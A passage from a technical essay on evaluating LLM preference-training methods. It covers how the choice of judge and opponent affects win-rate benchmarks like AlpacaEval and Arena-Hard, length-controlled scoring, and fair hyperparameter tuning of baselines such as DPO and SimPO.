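| Qwen3 235B | 57.6% | 0.844 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8% | 0.957 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 61.0% | 0.913 | 10 |
| o3-mini | 61.1% | 0.948 | 6 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted τ against each opponent's rank and got an inverted U, with the best opponents in the middle. The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model in the reference ranking, and the second worst was Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom. The most informative was o3-mini, which Arena-Hard v2.0 already uses. The middle is relative to the models under test, so a comparison of only the strongest models requires a stronger opponent.

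The most reliable part of the pattern is that o3 was the worst opponent under all five judges, whether Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the rankings with the judge's own reference ranking or with human votes in Chatbot Arena. The pattern is less clear for weaker models. Llama 4 Maverick was a better opponent than average under two of the other judges, perhaps because they ranked it differently.

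A smaller repeat on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 models and therefore 55 pairs, supports the curve at both ends. Using Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, as the opponent put 11 pairs in the wrong order, and using a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo put 6 in the wrong order. The two best opponents, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, each left only one pair in the wrong order.

All of these rankings use some of the same verdicts as the reference ranking, which makes them look somewhat better than they are. The human ranking is an independent check, but agreement with it is much lower. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, even the full set of comparisons orders about 25% of pairs differently from the human votes. With a single opponent, the figure ranges from 21% to 34% (with o3). It's unlikely that one opponent really gives a better ranking than all 22 together, so part of this range is probably noise.

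Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that choosing an opponent matters about as much as choosing a judge. τ with the human ranking differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judge, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst opponent, depending on the judge. (The paper's summary and detailed tables disagree slightly on some of these values.) But comparing these ranges tends to overstate the effect of the opponent, because there were 22 opponents and only five judges, and the range of a larger set is usually wider. The standard deviation, which is a fairer measure, is between 0.04 and 0.07 across opponents and about 0.07 across judges. Typical choices of opponent and judge therefore matter to a similar degree, though o3 is an unusually bad opponent.

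Changing the judge can also change individual models' scores a great deal, even when the opponent stays the same. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge of Arena-Hard, Yi-34B's win rate against GPT-4-0314 rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while a later version of GPT-4 fell from 37.9% to 30.6%.

### How a lopsided opponent uses up prompts

o3 is a poor opponent because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Those prompts can't change the ranking of the other models.

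The informative share of prompts for o3 is 45.5%, more than the one-third maximum this seems to imply, because the verdicts have five levels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a prompt as informative if one model loses narrowly and the other loses badly. An ordinary win rate treats both as losses, so fewer than 45.5% of the prompts are informative for it.

Even the best-placed opponent can separate only about half the pairs of models on a single prompt. Suppose the judge's preferences put all 22 models in a clear order and each verdict is a win or a loss. An opponent in the middle splits the other 21 models into groups of 10 and 11. Two models get different verdicts only if they are in different groups, which is true of 110 of the 210 pairs, or 52%. If the opponent beats 19 of the 21, only 38 pairs, or 18%, get different verdicts.

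The informative share was a fairly good guide to an opponent's quality, accounting for 59% of the variation in τ between opponents. Other factors also matter, since Gemma 3 27B produced the best ranking with an average share.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then calculated how many prompts are needed to compare two models. They used a sign test, which ignores prompts where the verdicts are the same and tests whether one model wins significantly more than half of the rest. The table gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The last two columns use the informative shares of o3-mini and o3.

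| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts required | Total prompts with 61% informative | Total prompts with 45% informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, which is enough to detect a 60% share with either opponent but not a 55% share with the best opponent. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would also be too few to detect a 55% share.

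If 61% of prompts are informative and each is a win for one model and a loss for the other, a model that wins 55% of them has a win rate 6.1 points higher than the other's (61% × (55% − 45%)). The median published gain in Anand's collection was about 7 points, so many gains are near or below the size these benchmarks can reliably detect.

Using the size of each win helps a little. In a simulation with an average informative share of 54%, a test that uses size needed 930 prompts to detect the same small difference, and the sign test needed 1,143, both more than 750.

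The table is probably optimistic for preference methods because it uses the share of informative prompts averaged over all pairs of models, including very different ones. Two versions of the same model, trained on the same data with slightly different methods, often write similar answers. They will usually get the same verdict more often than two unrelated models, which leaves fewer informative prompts.

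Adding prompts doesn't fully correct a bad choice of opponent either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew random samples of 50 to 750 prompts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. With about 600 prompts, the average ranking from a single opponent agreed with human votes almost as well as the ranking from the full set of comparisons. The ranking with o3 as the opponent agreed much less, even with all 750.

### Judges whose preferences go in circles

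Ranking models by their results against one opponent assumes that preferences are transitive. If A does better than B against the opponent, A should also beat B directly. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with two judges from 2023, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

For each prompt, Xu and colleagues took the answers of three models and had the judge compare all three pairs. They ran the judge on each pair twice in each order and averaged the four probabilities it returned, counting an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They called a prompt non-transitive if no ranking of the three answers fit the verdicts. The clearest case is a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They also included cases such as A tying with B and B tying with C while A beats C.

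| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best model clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

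The rates with ties overstate non-transitivity. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with 52% probability, and B to C with the same probability. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these small differences add up, and the judge should prefer A to C with 54% probability. The rule would count these as two ties and a win, and class the prompt as non-transitive, although the preferences are consistent. The columns without ties contain only true cycles, which occur on fewer than 3% of prompts. They are most common with GPT-4 Turbo when the three models are similar, as they usually are in a paper on a new method.

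Xu and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't require a cut-off for ties. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate what each probability should be given the other two, then measured how far the judge's actual probability was from that value. By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo was about twice as inconsistent as GPT-4 Turbo.

Much of the inconsistency comes from the order in which the judge sees the answers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, swapping the order reversed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. Averaging over both orders, instead of picking one at random, reduced GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%. When the three models were close, asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to order but raised its true cycles from 23 to 47 of the 805 prompts. Asking a judge to reason first, as Arena-Hard also does, therefore doesn't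 guarantee a consistent ranking.

Small inconsistencies between win rates can remain after averaging over prompts. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct contests, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus on 68% of prompts. If the win rates were consistent, GPT-4 Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus on 68%, but it won on 72%. The two OpenAI models are therefore level when compared directly, but GPT-4 Turbo leads by 4 points when Claude 3 Opus is the opponent.

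Xu and colleagues found no complete cycle between whole models when they averaged over both orders, but found one when they used a single verdict in a random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

They then ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model as the opponent once. Only 20% of the models had the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. This measure is stricter than the one Don-Yehiya and colleagues used, because two nearly equal models that swap places both count as having moved, which helps explain why the results look worse.

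Some of this instability comes from the opponent, which can change the ranking even if the judge is perfectly consistent on every prompt. Suppose half of the prompts ask for code and half for stories. Model A has a strength of 1 on code and 0 on stories, and model B has the reverse, so they are equally good overall. One opponent has a strength of 3 on code and 0 on stories, and the other has the reverse.

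| | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent that is strong on code | 31.0% | 38.9% |
| Opponent that is strong on stories | 38.9% | 31.0% |

An opponent that is very strong on code beats both models under test on most code prompts, so the story prompts decide the ranking. A fixed opponent therefore implicitly gives more weight to the kinds of prompts on which it is close in strength to those models. Tournaments reduce this effect by using many opponents.

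### Correcting a win rate for length

The length-controlled win rate comes from a regression that Dubois and colleagues fit to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry difference in strength between the tested model m and the opponent b. The second depends on ΔL, the difference in length between their answers, divided by its standard deviation s. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, extra length matters less and less. In the third term, γ_x measures how difficult prompt x is, based on the opponent's results on it, and ψ measures how strongly a model's results depend on that difficulty.

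They then drop the length term and average the predictions over all prompts. Suppose the strength term is −1, the length coefficient is 0.8, the answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, and the prompt has no difficulty effect. The length term adds 0.61 log-odds, so the predicted win rate is 40% with it and 27% without it.

Dubois and colleagues estimate each prompt's difficulty once, from many models together, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change older scores. The correction also leaves the opponent's own score at 50%.

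Correcting for length matters most for preference-trained models, which often write long answers. One Mistral model, trained with DPO and using best-of-16 sampling, wrote answers 28% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers little more than half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. The Mistral model had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for GPT-4. After the correction, their win rates were 30.0% and 30.2%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

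The correction works better for some models than for others. Dubois and colleagues compared concise and detailed answers from several models, and the table shows the difference in win rate for each model.

| Model | Raw difference | Length-controlled difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.4 points | 9.7 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.2 points | 12.1 points |
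| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13.8 points | 12.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.4 points | 6.2 points |

For the last three models, most of the difference remains. Some of it may reflect a difference in quality, because a very short answer can leave out something useful. But a developer can still exploit it by adjusting answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the requested length moved the length-controlled win rate of one 8-billion-parameter model between 23% and 29%.

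The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most answers to a few characters and leave intact only the good ones that are about as long as the opponent's. The regression would then attribute the short answers' losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large length coefficients, which reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still above the original 3.7%.

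Length control leaves other biases in place, such as judges' preference for lists or for answers like their own. A length-controlled win rate also depends on the opponent, because it estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the opponent's. If a model always writes much shorter answers than the opponent, its score is an estimate for longer answers that it never wrote.

Dubois and colleagues can use their fitted regression to predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, and so the whole leaderboard for a different opponent. This makes old scores easier to compare with new ones, but it relies on preferences being transitive. It also can't recover differences that the judge's original comparisons didn't capture. If GPT-4 Turbo beats two models equally clearly on a prompt, that result gives no evidence about which of them is better on it.

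### Strong fixed opponents and natural opponents

The main argument for a strong fixed opponent is that it leaves room for improvement. If the best models win on 30% of prompts, a benchmark can record years of progress before scores reach a ceiling. A fixed opponent also makes results comparable over time. Anyone can place a new model on the same scale as earlier ones with one verdict per prompt, if the judge and prompts also stay the same.

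These advantages have limits. The headroom consists of prompts that every current model loses, so those prompts can't distinguish current models from each other. Scores also stop being comparable when the maintainers replace the opponent, as those of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have done. An opponent somewhat stronger than the tested models is a reasonable compromise. A small improvement in strength moves the score 84% as far at a 30% win rate as it would at 50%, but only 19% as far at 5%.

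When a paper proposes a new preference method, a more natural opponent is often the model trained with the method it is meant to improve on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend this comparison whenever such a model exists. If the new method is a proposed improvement to DPO, the judge can compare the new model's answers directly with the DPO model's, so the win rate tests the claimed improvement.

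A direct comparison also requires fewer prompts. Models A and B from the start of this section differ by 0.4 log-odds, so A wins about 60% of direct contests. Detecting this difference takes 153 prompts if there are no ties, according to Don-Yehiya and colleagues' table. Comparing A and B through an evenly matched third model, where 50.5% of prompts are informative, takes about 300. Comparing them through an opponent of strength −3 or 3 takes about 1,660. The direct comparison doesn't rely on transitive preferences either.

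Comparing models directly with each other doesn't always take more verdicts than comparing each with an outside opponent. With three models, both approaches take three verdicts per prompt. The number of pairs grows quickly as models are added, but a paper on one new method usually needs only the pairs that include that method.

The natural opponent also has limits. If the two models often write nearly identical answers, many verdicts will be ties. The result also can't be compared with win rates in other papers, and a 60% win rate doesn't show whether both models are good or both are poor. A paper can address these limits by reporting the direct win rate as evidence for the method and a standard benchmark score to show how good the models are overall.

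A direct win rate also depends on how well the researchers trained the opposing model. If they trained the DPO model with poor settings, the new method can win easily without being better. Using a third model as the opponent wouldn't reveal this either.

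## Checking that the competing method was trained fairly

Published AlpacaEval 2 win rates for DPO on the same Llama model differ by about 15 points, so a new method could clearly beat one DPO model and clearly lose to another. It therefore makes sense to check how well the researchers trained the competing method before crediting a gain to a new idea.

A competing method can end up weak, or only look weak, in several ways:

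- The researchers tune their own method and run the older one with default settings.
- The older method starts from a worse checkpoint (a saved version of the model).
- The two methods learn from different data.
- The older method's training run collapses, leaving a model that has lost abilities it used to have, and nobody repeats the run.
- The scoring software rejects correct answers because of their format, and only one of the methods happens to teach the format it expects.

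### The settings in DPO and SimPO

In both losses, y_w is the chosen answer to a prompt and y_l the rejected one. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the starting model gives to it. The DPO loss for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is:

DPO loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))])

The part in square brackets is how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the two answers. As this amount grows, the pressure to widen the gap further falls in proportion to σ(−β × amount). The pressure drops to about a quarter of its initial strength when the amount reaches 20 if β is 0.1, or about 670 if β is 0.003. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from its starting point.

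SimPO uses averages per token instead, with |y| as the answer's length in tokens:

SimPO loss = −ln σ(β × [ln π(y_w) / |y_w| − ln π(y_l) / |y_l|] − γ)

The extra setting γ is a margin. The model meets it when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by γ/β.

The same β has a much smaller effect in SimPO than in DPO, because SimPO applies it to an average log-probability per token and DPO applies it to a total. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens, the chosen one's log-probability averages 0.1 higher per token, and the starting model gave both the same log-probability. With β at 0.1, the β term is 2 in DPO but only 0.01 in SimPO, so SimPO needs a much larger β to have a similar effect.

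Results also depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and on the number of passes through the data.

### Twenty losses with the same settings

For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) wrote a single training program in which methods can differ only in their loss, and used it on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the largest experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 losses, including plain DPO, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested the results on the 1,319 school maths problems in GSM8K.

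Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, and the runner-up averaged 53.6%. After correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

This is good evidence against large, dependable gains from changing the loss. It doesn't show that the losses are equally good, because ORPO's 4.1-point lead was too small for the test to confirm. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training at exactly the same value in all five runs, because a bug kept the order of the training data fixed. Identical training should give identical models, yet the published accuracies vary between runs for every loss.

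Li also compared five methods at two model sizes: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, SimPO, IPO and KTO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, and KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

| Method | 1.5 billion, strict matching | 7 billion, strict matching | 7 billion, flexible matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.36% | 76.42% | 80.29% |
| IPO | 52.24% | 81.35% | 83.09% |
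| KTO | 51.15% | 80.21% | 82.49% |
| DPO | 49.08% | 83.85% | 84.99% |
| SimPO | 38.67% | 85.82% | 80.97% |

Under strict matching, SimPO moves from last place on the smaller model to first on the larger one, while supervised fine-tuning drops from first to last. Nine of the ten pairs of methods change order; the exception is IPO and KTO, where IPO stays ahead. Li concludes that results on small models don't predict results on larger ones. A researcher who tested a new method against SimPO on the smaller model would have beaten it easily but learned little about how the two methods compare on the larger one.

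### Correct answers in the wrong format

Strict matching accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible matching looks for the number elsewhere in the text. For Li's 3-billion-parameter model, the conclusion depends on which one is used.

| 3-billion-parameter model | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
| Before Li's training | 10.69% | 62.93% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.04% | 44.28% |
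| DPO | 16.45% | 42.91% |
| SimPO | 6.90% | 40.56% |

The starting model solved most of the problems but seldom wrote the result in the required format. DPO seems to improve it by 5.8 points under strict matching but makes it 20 points worse under flexible matching. All three trained models score far below the starting model under flexible matching, so a new method that left the score unchanged would look like a large advance over any of them.

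Format also accounts for part of the reversal between sizes. With flexible matching, SimPO ranks fourth of five at 7 billion parameters, and six pairs of methods change order between sizes instead of nine. At 1.5 billion, the order is the same under both rules. Li acknowledges that format contributes, and infers that SimPO's answers are unusually well formatted because its strict score is 4.9 points above its flexible one. But a higher strict score also means that flexible matching extracted the wrong number from some answers whose marked result was right, which could happen if the model kept writing after finishing the problem.

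### Why identical settings are not equal tuning

Li used the same learning rate for every method and a β of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO. This removes differences between training programs, but it favours methods that work well with those values.

SimPO is the clearest case. Li set γ to 0.5 and β to 0.1, so γ/β was 5. To meet that margin, the chosen answer's tokens would have to be, on geometric average, about 148 times (e⁵) as likely as the rejected answer's. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that SimPO's developers recommend a ratio of 0.5, which requires tokens only 1.65 times as likely. Gorbatovski and colleagues also searched for SimPO's best β in six combinations of model and task, and found values from 0.5 to 20, which are 5 to 200 times Li's.

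With Li's values for β and γ, SimPO gives pairs the model already ranks correctly almost as much weight as pairs it still gets wrong. A pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(γ − β × difference), where the difference is the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. As the difference grows from 0 to 1, σ falls only from 0.62 to 0.60. With β at 1 and γ at 0.5, it would fall from 0.62 to 0.38.

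Li says the 20 variants used their published default settings because practitioners usually do the same and tuning every variant would take a lot of compute. This is a reasonable way to test what a method achieves without tuning, but Li's SimPO values don't match the recommended ratio. Poor SimPO settings may therefore explain most of the one significant result among the 20 variants. They can't explain everything, though, because SimPO came first under strict matching at 7 billion parameters with the same values.

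The 7-billion-parameter runs may also have been poorly tuned. Li trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but kept the learning rate used for full training. LoRA usually works best with a higher rate. Supervised fine-tuning improved the 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.6 points, so that run may have changed the model very little. Li found almost no effect of LoRA at 3 billion parameters, but used strict scores, which mostly reflect format at that size.

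Supervised fine-tuning used the official solutions to GSM8K's training problems, while the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at them, so comparing the two also compares their training data. Maths problems also have a single right answer, whereas developers mostly need preference methods for requests that don't. Even on other maths, the differences between methods nearly disappeared. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods that were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K were only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Li's results are therefore weak evidence about which loss would do best on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

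### Eight methods after tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately and tested the resulting models on the benchmarks that papers on preference methods normally use. In their main experiment, they applied eight methods to the same Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint, using the same 61,135 preference pairs. They planned to try at least six values of β with four learning rates for each method, with some exceptions. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

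The table shows the number of combinations in the main search, the best settings, and the resulting win rate on Arena-Hard. Pairwise losses compare the chosen answer's score with the rejected one's, while pointwise losses treat the two scores separately.

| Method | Type | Combinations | Best β | Best learning rate (×10⁻⁷) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 1.0 | 6 | 21.5% |
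| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 0.5 | 5 | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 0.001 | 10 | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 0.003 | 10 | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 0.003 | 3 | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 0.0003 | 3 | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 0.0003 | 3 | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 0.1 | 7 | 13.5% |

The margins of error are just under 2 points either way, so the ranking of the four pairwise methods is uncertain. On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight methods beat the reference summaries in 90.2% to 92.6% of comparisons, and ASFT did so in 87.2%. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that many published advantages over DPO disappear when every method is tuned.

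The best β for DPO was 0.003 in the main experiment and ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 across six combinations of model and task. A common default, 0.1, was best in only one of the six. A paper that tunes its own method but leaves DPO at 0.1 could be comparing it with a poorly tuned DPO.

Tuning mattered most for ASFT and ORPO, whose original versions have no β. Adding one and tuning it raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.46 points and ASFT's by 8.27. On the summarisation task, the same change raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points.

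The starting checkpoint can have just as large an effect. The original version of ORPO combines supervised and preference training in a single stage and starts from a model that has had neither. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, that version had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%, 8.6 points below DPO's 23.4%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues did the supervised training first and then applied only the preference part of ORPO's loss, it reached 24.1%, 0.7 points above DPO.

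### How an unequal search creates a gain

Trying more settings raises the best score even if the settings make no difference. Suppose researchers try 24 settings for a new method and one for DPO, and all 25 models are equally good. Each score varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about the standard error that Gorbatovski and colleagues report for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. On average, the best of the 24 will score about 1.6 points above the DPO run, nearly three times the 0.55 points by which CPO beat DPO in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. In practice, all the models answer the same prompts, so some of the error is shared and the effect is smaller.

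The search by Gorbatovski and colleagues was also unequal, with 7 combinations of settings for SimPO and 36 for NCA. They also judged the settings on the same benchmarks they used to report results, which makes the best scores somewhat too high. Neither problem explains the ranking, because SimPO came first after the smallest search and NCA came near the bottom after the largest. SimPO probably needed much less searching because its developers had given advice on γ/β. Every pairwise method also stayed ahead of every pointwise one on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 when the scores for each method's three best settings were averaged.

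A more serious weakness is that many of the best settings lie at the edge of the search range. DPO and IPO did best with the highest learning rate tried, and three of the four pointwise methods did best with the lowest. A wider search might have improved any of these methods, and it's hard to say which would have gained most.

### Methods that still differ after tuning

The best evidence for a real difference between methods is the gap between the pairwise and pointwise groups. On Arena-Hard, the four pairwise methods average 20.1% and the four pointwise methods 15.3%, and the weakest pairwise method beats the strongest pointwise one. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight methods, only one picks the four best, so a test based on this count gives p = 1/70, or about 0.014, the lowest value possible with eight methods split evenly. Gorbatovski and colleagues got the same value on every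 metric for the 8-billion-parameter model. They also found that every pairwise method beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B.

A more direct test keeps the scoring method fixed and changes only whether the loss compares two answers' scores. ORPO and ASFT both use an answer's log-odds as its score. Pairwise ORPO reached 20.9% on Arena-Hard, and pointwise ASFT reached 13.5%. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran two more tests of this kind with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on six sets of maths problems, which need no judge. With one kind of score, the pairwise version solved 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%. With the other, the figures were 28.4% and 27.5%. All four versions went through a search for the best settings.

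The proposed explanation starts from the fact that the pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected scores, while ASFT's pointwise loss depends on each score separately. Suppose β is 1, the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. The pairwise loss, −ln σ(3 − 1), is 0.13. If both scores fall by 2, it stays at 0.13, but the ASFT loss, −ln σ(s_chosen) − ln σ(−s_rejected), falls from 1.36 to 0.63. The model can therefore lower the ASFT loss by shifting both scores, even though this doesn't improve their order.

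Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pointwise method uses some of the model's capacity on such shifts. In a simulation with very small neural networks, they added a bonus to the scores of both answers for half of the prompts. Pairwise losses did better than pointwise losses in medium-sized networks, but the gap was small in the smallest networks and vanished in the largest. Without the bonus, the two kinds of loss did equally well. This fits the results on real models, where pairwise and pointwise methods were hard to tell apart with a 3-billion-parameter model and on the easy summarisation task.

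A ceiling could also explain part of the summarisation result. With ties counted as half a win, ASFT trails DPO by 4 points on summarisation and 5.5 on Arena-Hard, but both gaps are about 0.4 in log-odds. The ceiling isn't the whole explanation, because the other three pointwise methods did as well as DPO on summarisation.

These results support a narrower claim than most papers on new methods make. One broad choice in loss design seems to matter for some models and tasks, but there is much less evidence that the many pairwise variants differ from each other.

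### Random selection and collapsed runs

The competing method can also be a way of choosing training data. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the model writes new answers during training and a judge labels pairs of them. Active selection first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs of answers whose implied rewards differ most. The competing method picks pairs at random. Both methods had the same number of labels and training steps, and each ran with three seeds.

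Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. In the harmlessness task with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had a higher win rate for all three models, by 3 to 19 points. Active selection preserved slightly more accuracy on standard benchmarks, but each round of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection.

When a weak reward model was the judge, Llama 3.2 3B averaged a 96.5% win rate with active selection and 73.7% with random selection, an apparent gain of 22.8 points. But the standard deviation across the three random runs was 38.7 points, compared with 0.3 for active selection. Two runs at 96% and one at 29% would give that average and spread. If that is what happened, the entire gain comes from one failed run, and random selection matched active selection in the other two.

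One failed run out of three is still evidence that a method is less reliable, but three runs are too few to estimate how often collapse happens. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may help mainly by preventing collapse in fragile set-ups. A paper should report that benefit separately from any improvement in the models themselves.

A win rate alone may not reveal a collapse. In one run with Gemma 2B, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to none, and by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The reward model still preferred them to the original model's answers more than 70% of the time. Other collapsed models wrote fluent sentences that had nothing to do with the question. Reading a few answers would have exposed both problems.

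### A gain of 12 points over DPO

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reward calibration, an add-on for existing methods. It addresses a known side effect of DPO, in which lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen one.

The side effect occurs because the two answers often pull the model's weights in similar directions. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which show how changing the weights would affect each answer, and let d_w and d_l be the weights that the loss gives them. In a small training step, the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to:

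d_w × ‖s_w‖² − d_l × (s_w · s_l)

DPO always sets d_w equal to d_l. Suppose both are 1, s_w has length 1, s_l has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The change for the chosen answer is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it becomes less likely. The add-on sets d_w/d_l to ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, which is 1.5 here. With d_w at 1.5 and d_l at 1, the change for the chosen answer is 1.5 − 1.2 = +0.3, so it becomes more likely, and the rejected answer still becomes less likely.

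On Mistral 7B, the add-on raised DPO's average over six benchmarks by 12.18 points, from 24.26 to 36.44. It raised SimPO's average by 0.01, from 36.36, and CPO's by 0.39, from 35.86. (CPO here is contrastive preference optimization, not the CPO that beat DPO by 0.55 points.) These uneven gains suggest a problem with the DPO run, and the individual scores make this more likely. The last column shows another method, DDRO, whose run clearly failed.

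| Benchmark | DPO | DPO with the add-on | DDRO without the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 11.66 | 30.31 | 11.66 |
| BBH | 29.12 | 44.83 | 29.12 |
| ARC | 22.70 | 60.92 | 22.70 |
| MuSR | 41.53 | 41.67 | 35.71 |
| MATH | 2.93 | 2.70 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K | 37.60 | 38.21 | 0.00 |

DPO and DDRO have identical scores, to two decimal places, on MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC. These three of the six benchmarks account for 12.10 of the 12.18 points. The ARC and MMLU-Pro scores are close to what guessing would give, and two models that always picked the same option would get identical scores.

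An ordinary collapse doesn't fit the rest of the table, though. The DPO model solved 37.6% of GSM8K problems, as many as a healthy model, while DDRO solved none. A model that could no longer answer school science questions would be unlikely to do that well. An evaluation error or a mix-up between result files seems at least as plausible as a training failure. Running the three tests again on the same checkpoint would show whether training had failed.

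Chen and colleagues also trained for two passes through the data instead of one. Plain DPO then averaged 36.84, and the add-on raised this by 0.09 points. A row labelled "Baseline", presumably the model before preference training, averages 36.13. The one-pass DPO result was therefore about 12 points below the starting model, and the add-on mostly recovered that loss.

Chen and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the add-on mainly stabilises weak runs on Mistral 7B and has little effect on strong ones. This is much more cautious than an interpretation based on the 12.18 points alone, but it still assumes that the weak run was a training problem. One run per method isn't enough to establish that the add-on prevents such failures.

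Results on other models are a better guide to the add-on's effect. Adding it raised DPO's average by 1.86 points on Pythia 2.8B and 0.48 on Qwen2.5 7B. On Pythia, DPO with the add-on also won 70.56% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, apparently against DPO without it. These gains may be real, but Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method on a given model, so a better-tuned DPO might have achieved some of them without the add-on.

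### A fair protocol

In a fair comparison, all methods start from the same checkpoint and train on the same preference pairs. If a new method needs extra data or an extra training stage, researchers can give the older method the same data or stage in a separate run. The difference between that run and the new method's results then shows how much of the gain came from the method itself.

Each method should get the same tuning budget, measured in training runs or computing time, but the range of values searched should suit the method. A β range of 0.001 to 0.1 suits DPO but would be useless for SimPO. The paper should report the values it tried, the best ones, and the benchmark or prompts used to choose them. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the search should continue beyond it. The final values should be chosen using prompts outside the reported test.

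This takes a lot of compute, but it is feasible. Each training run by Gorbatovski and colleagues took 3 to 6 hours on eight GPUs, so a search over 24 combinations would take 24 to 48 GPU-days per method. Researchers with less compute can try six settings for each method, which is still fairer than running a large search for the new method and none for the old one.

The results table should include the starting model. If the competing method scores below it, as DPO did on Mistral 7B, the researchers should look for a collapse or a scoring error before claiming a gain. They can repeat the run with new seeds, read some answers, check answer lengths, and score short answers with strict and flexible matching. The paper should report any failed runs, the number of attempts, and the results with and without the failed runs.

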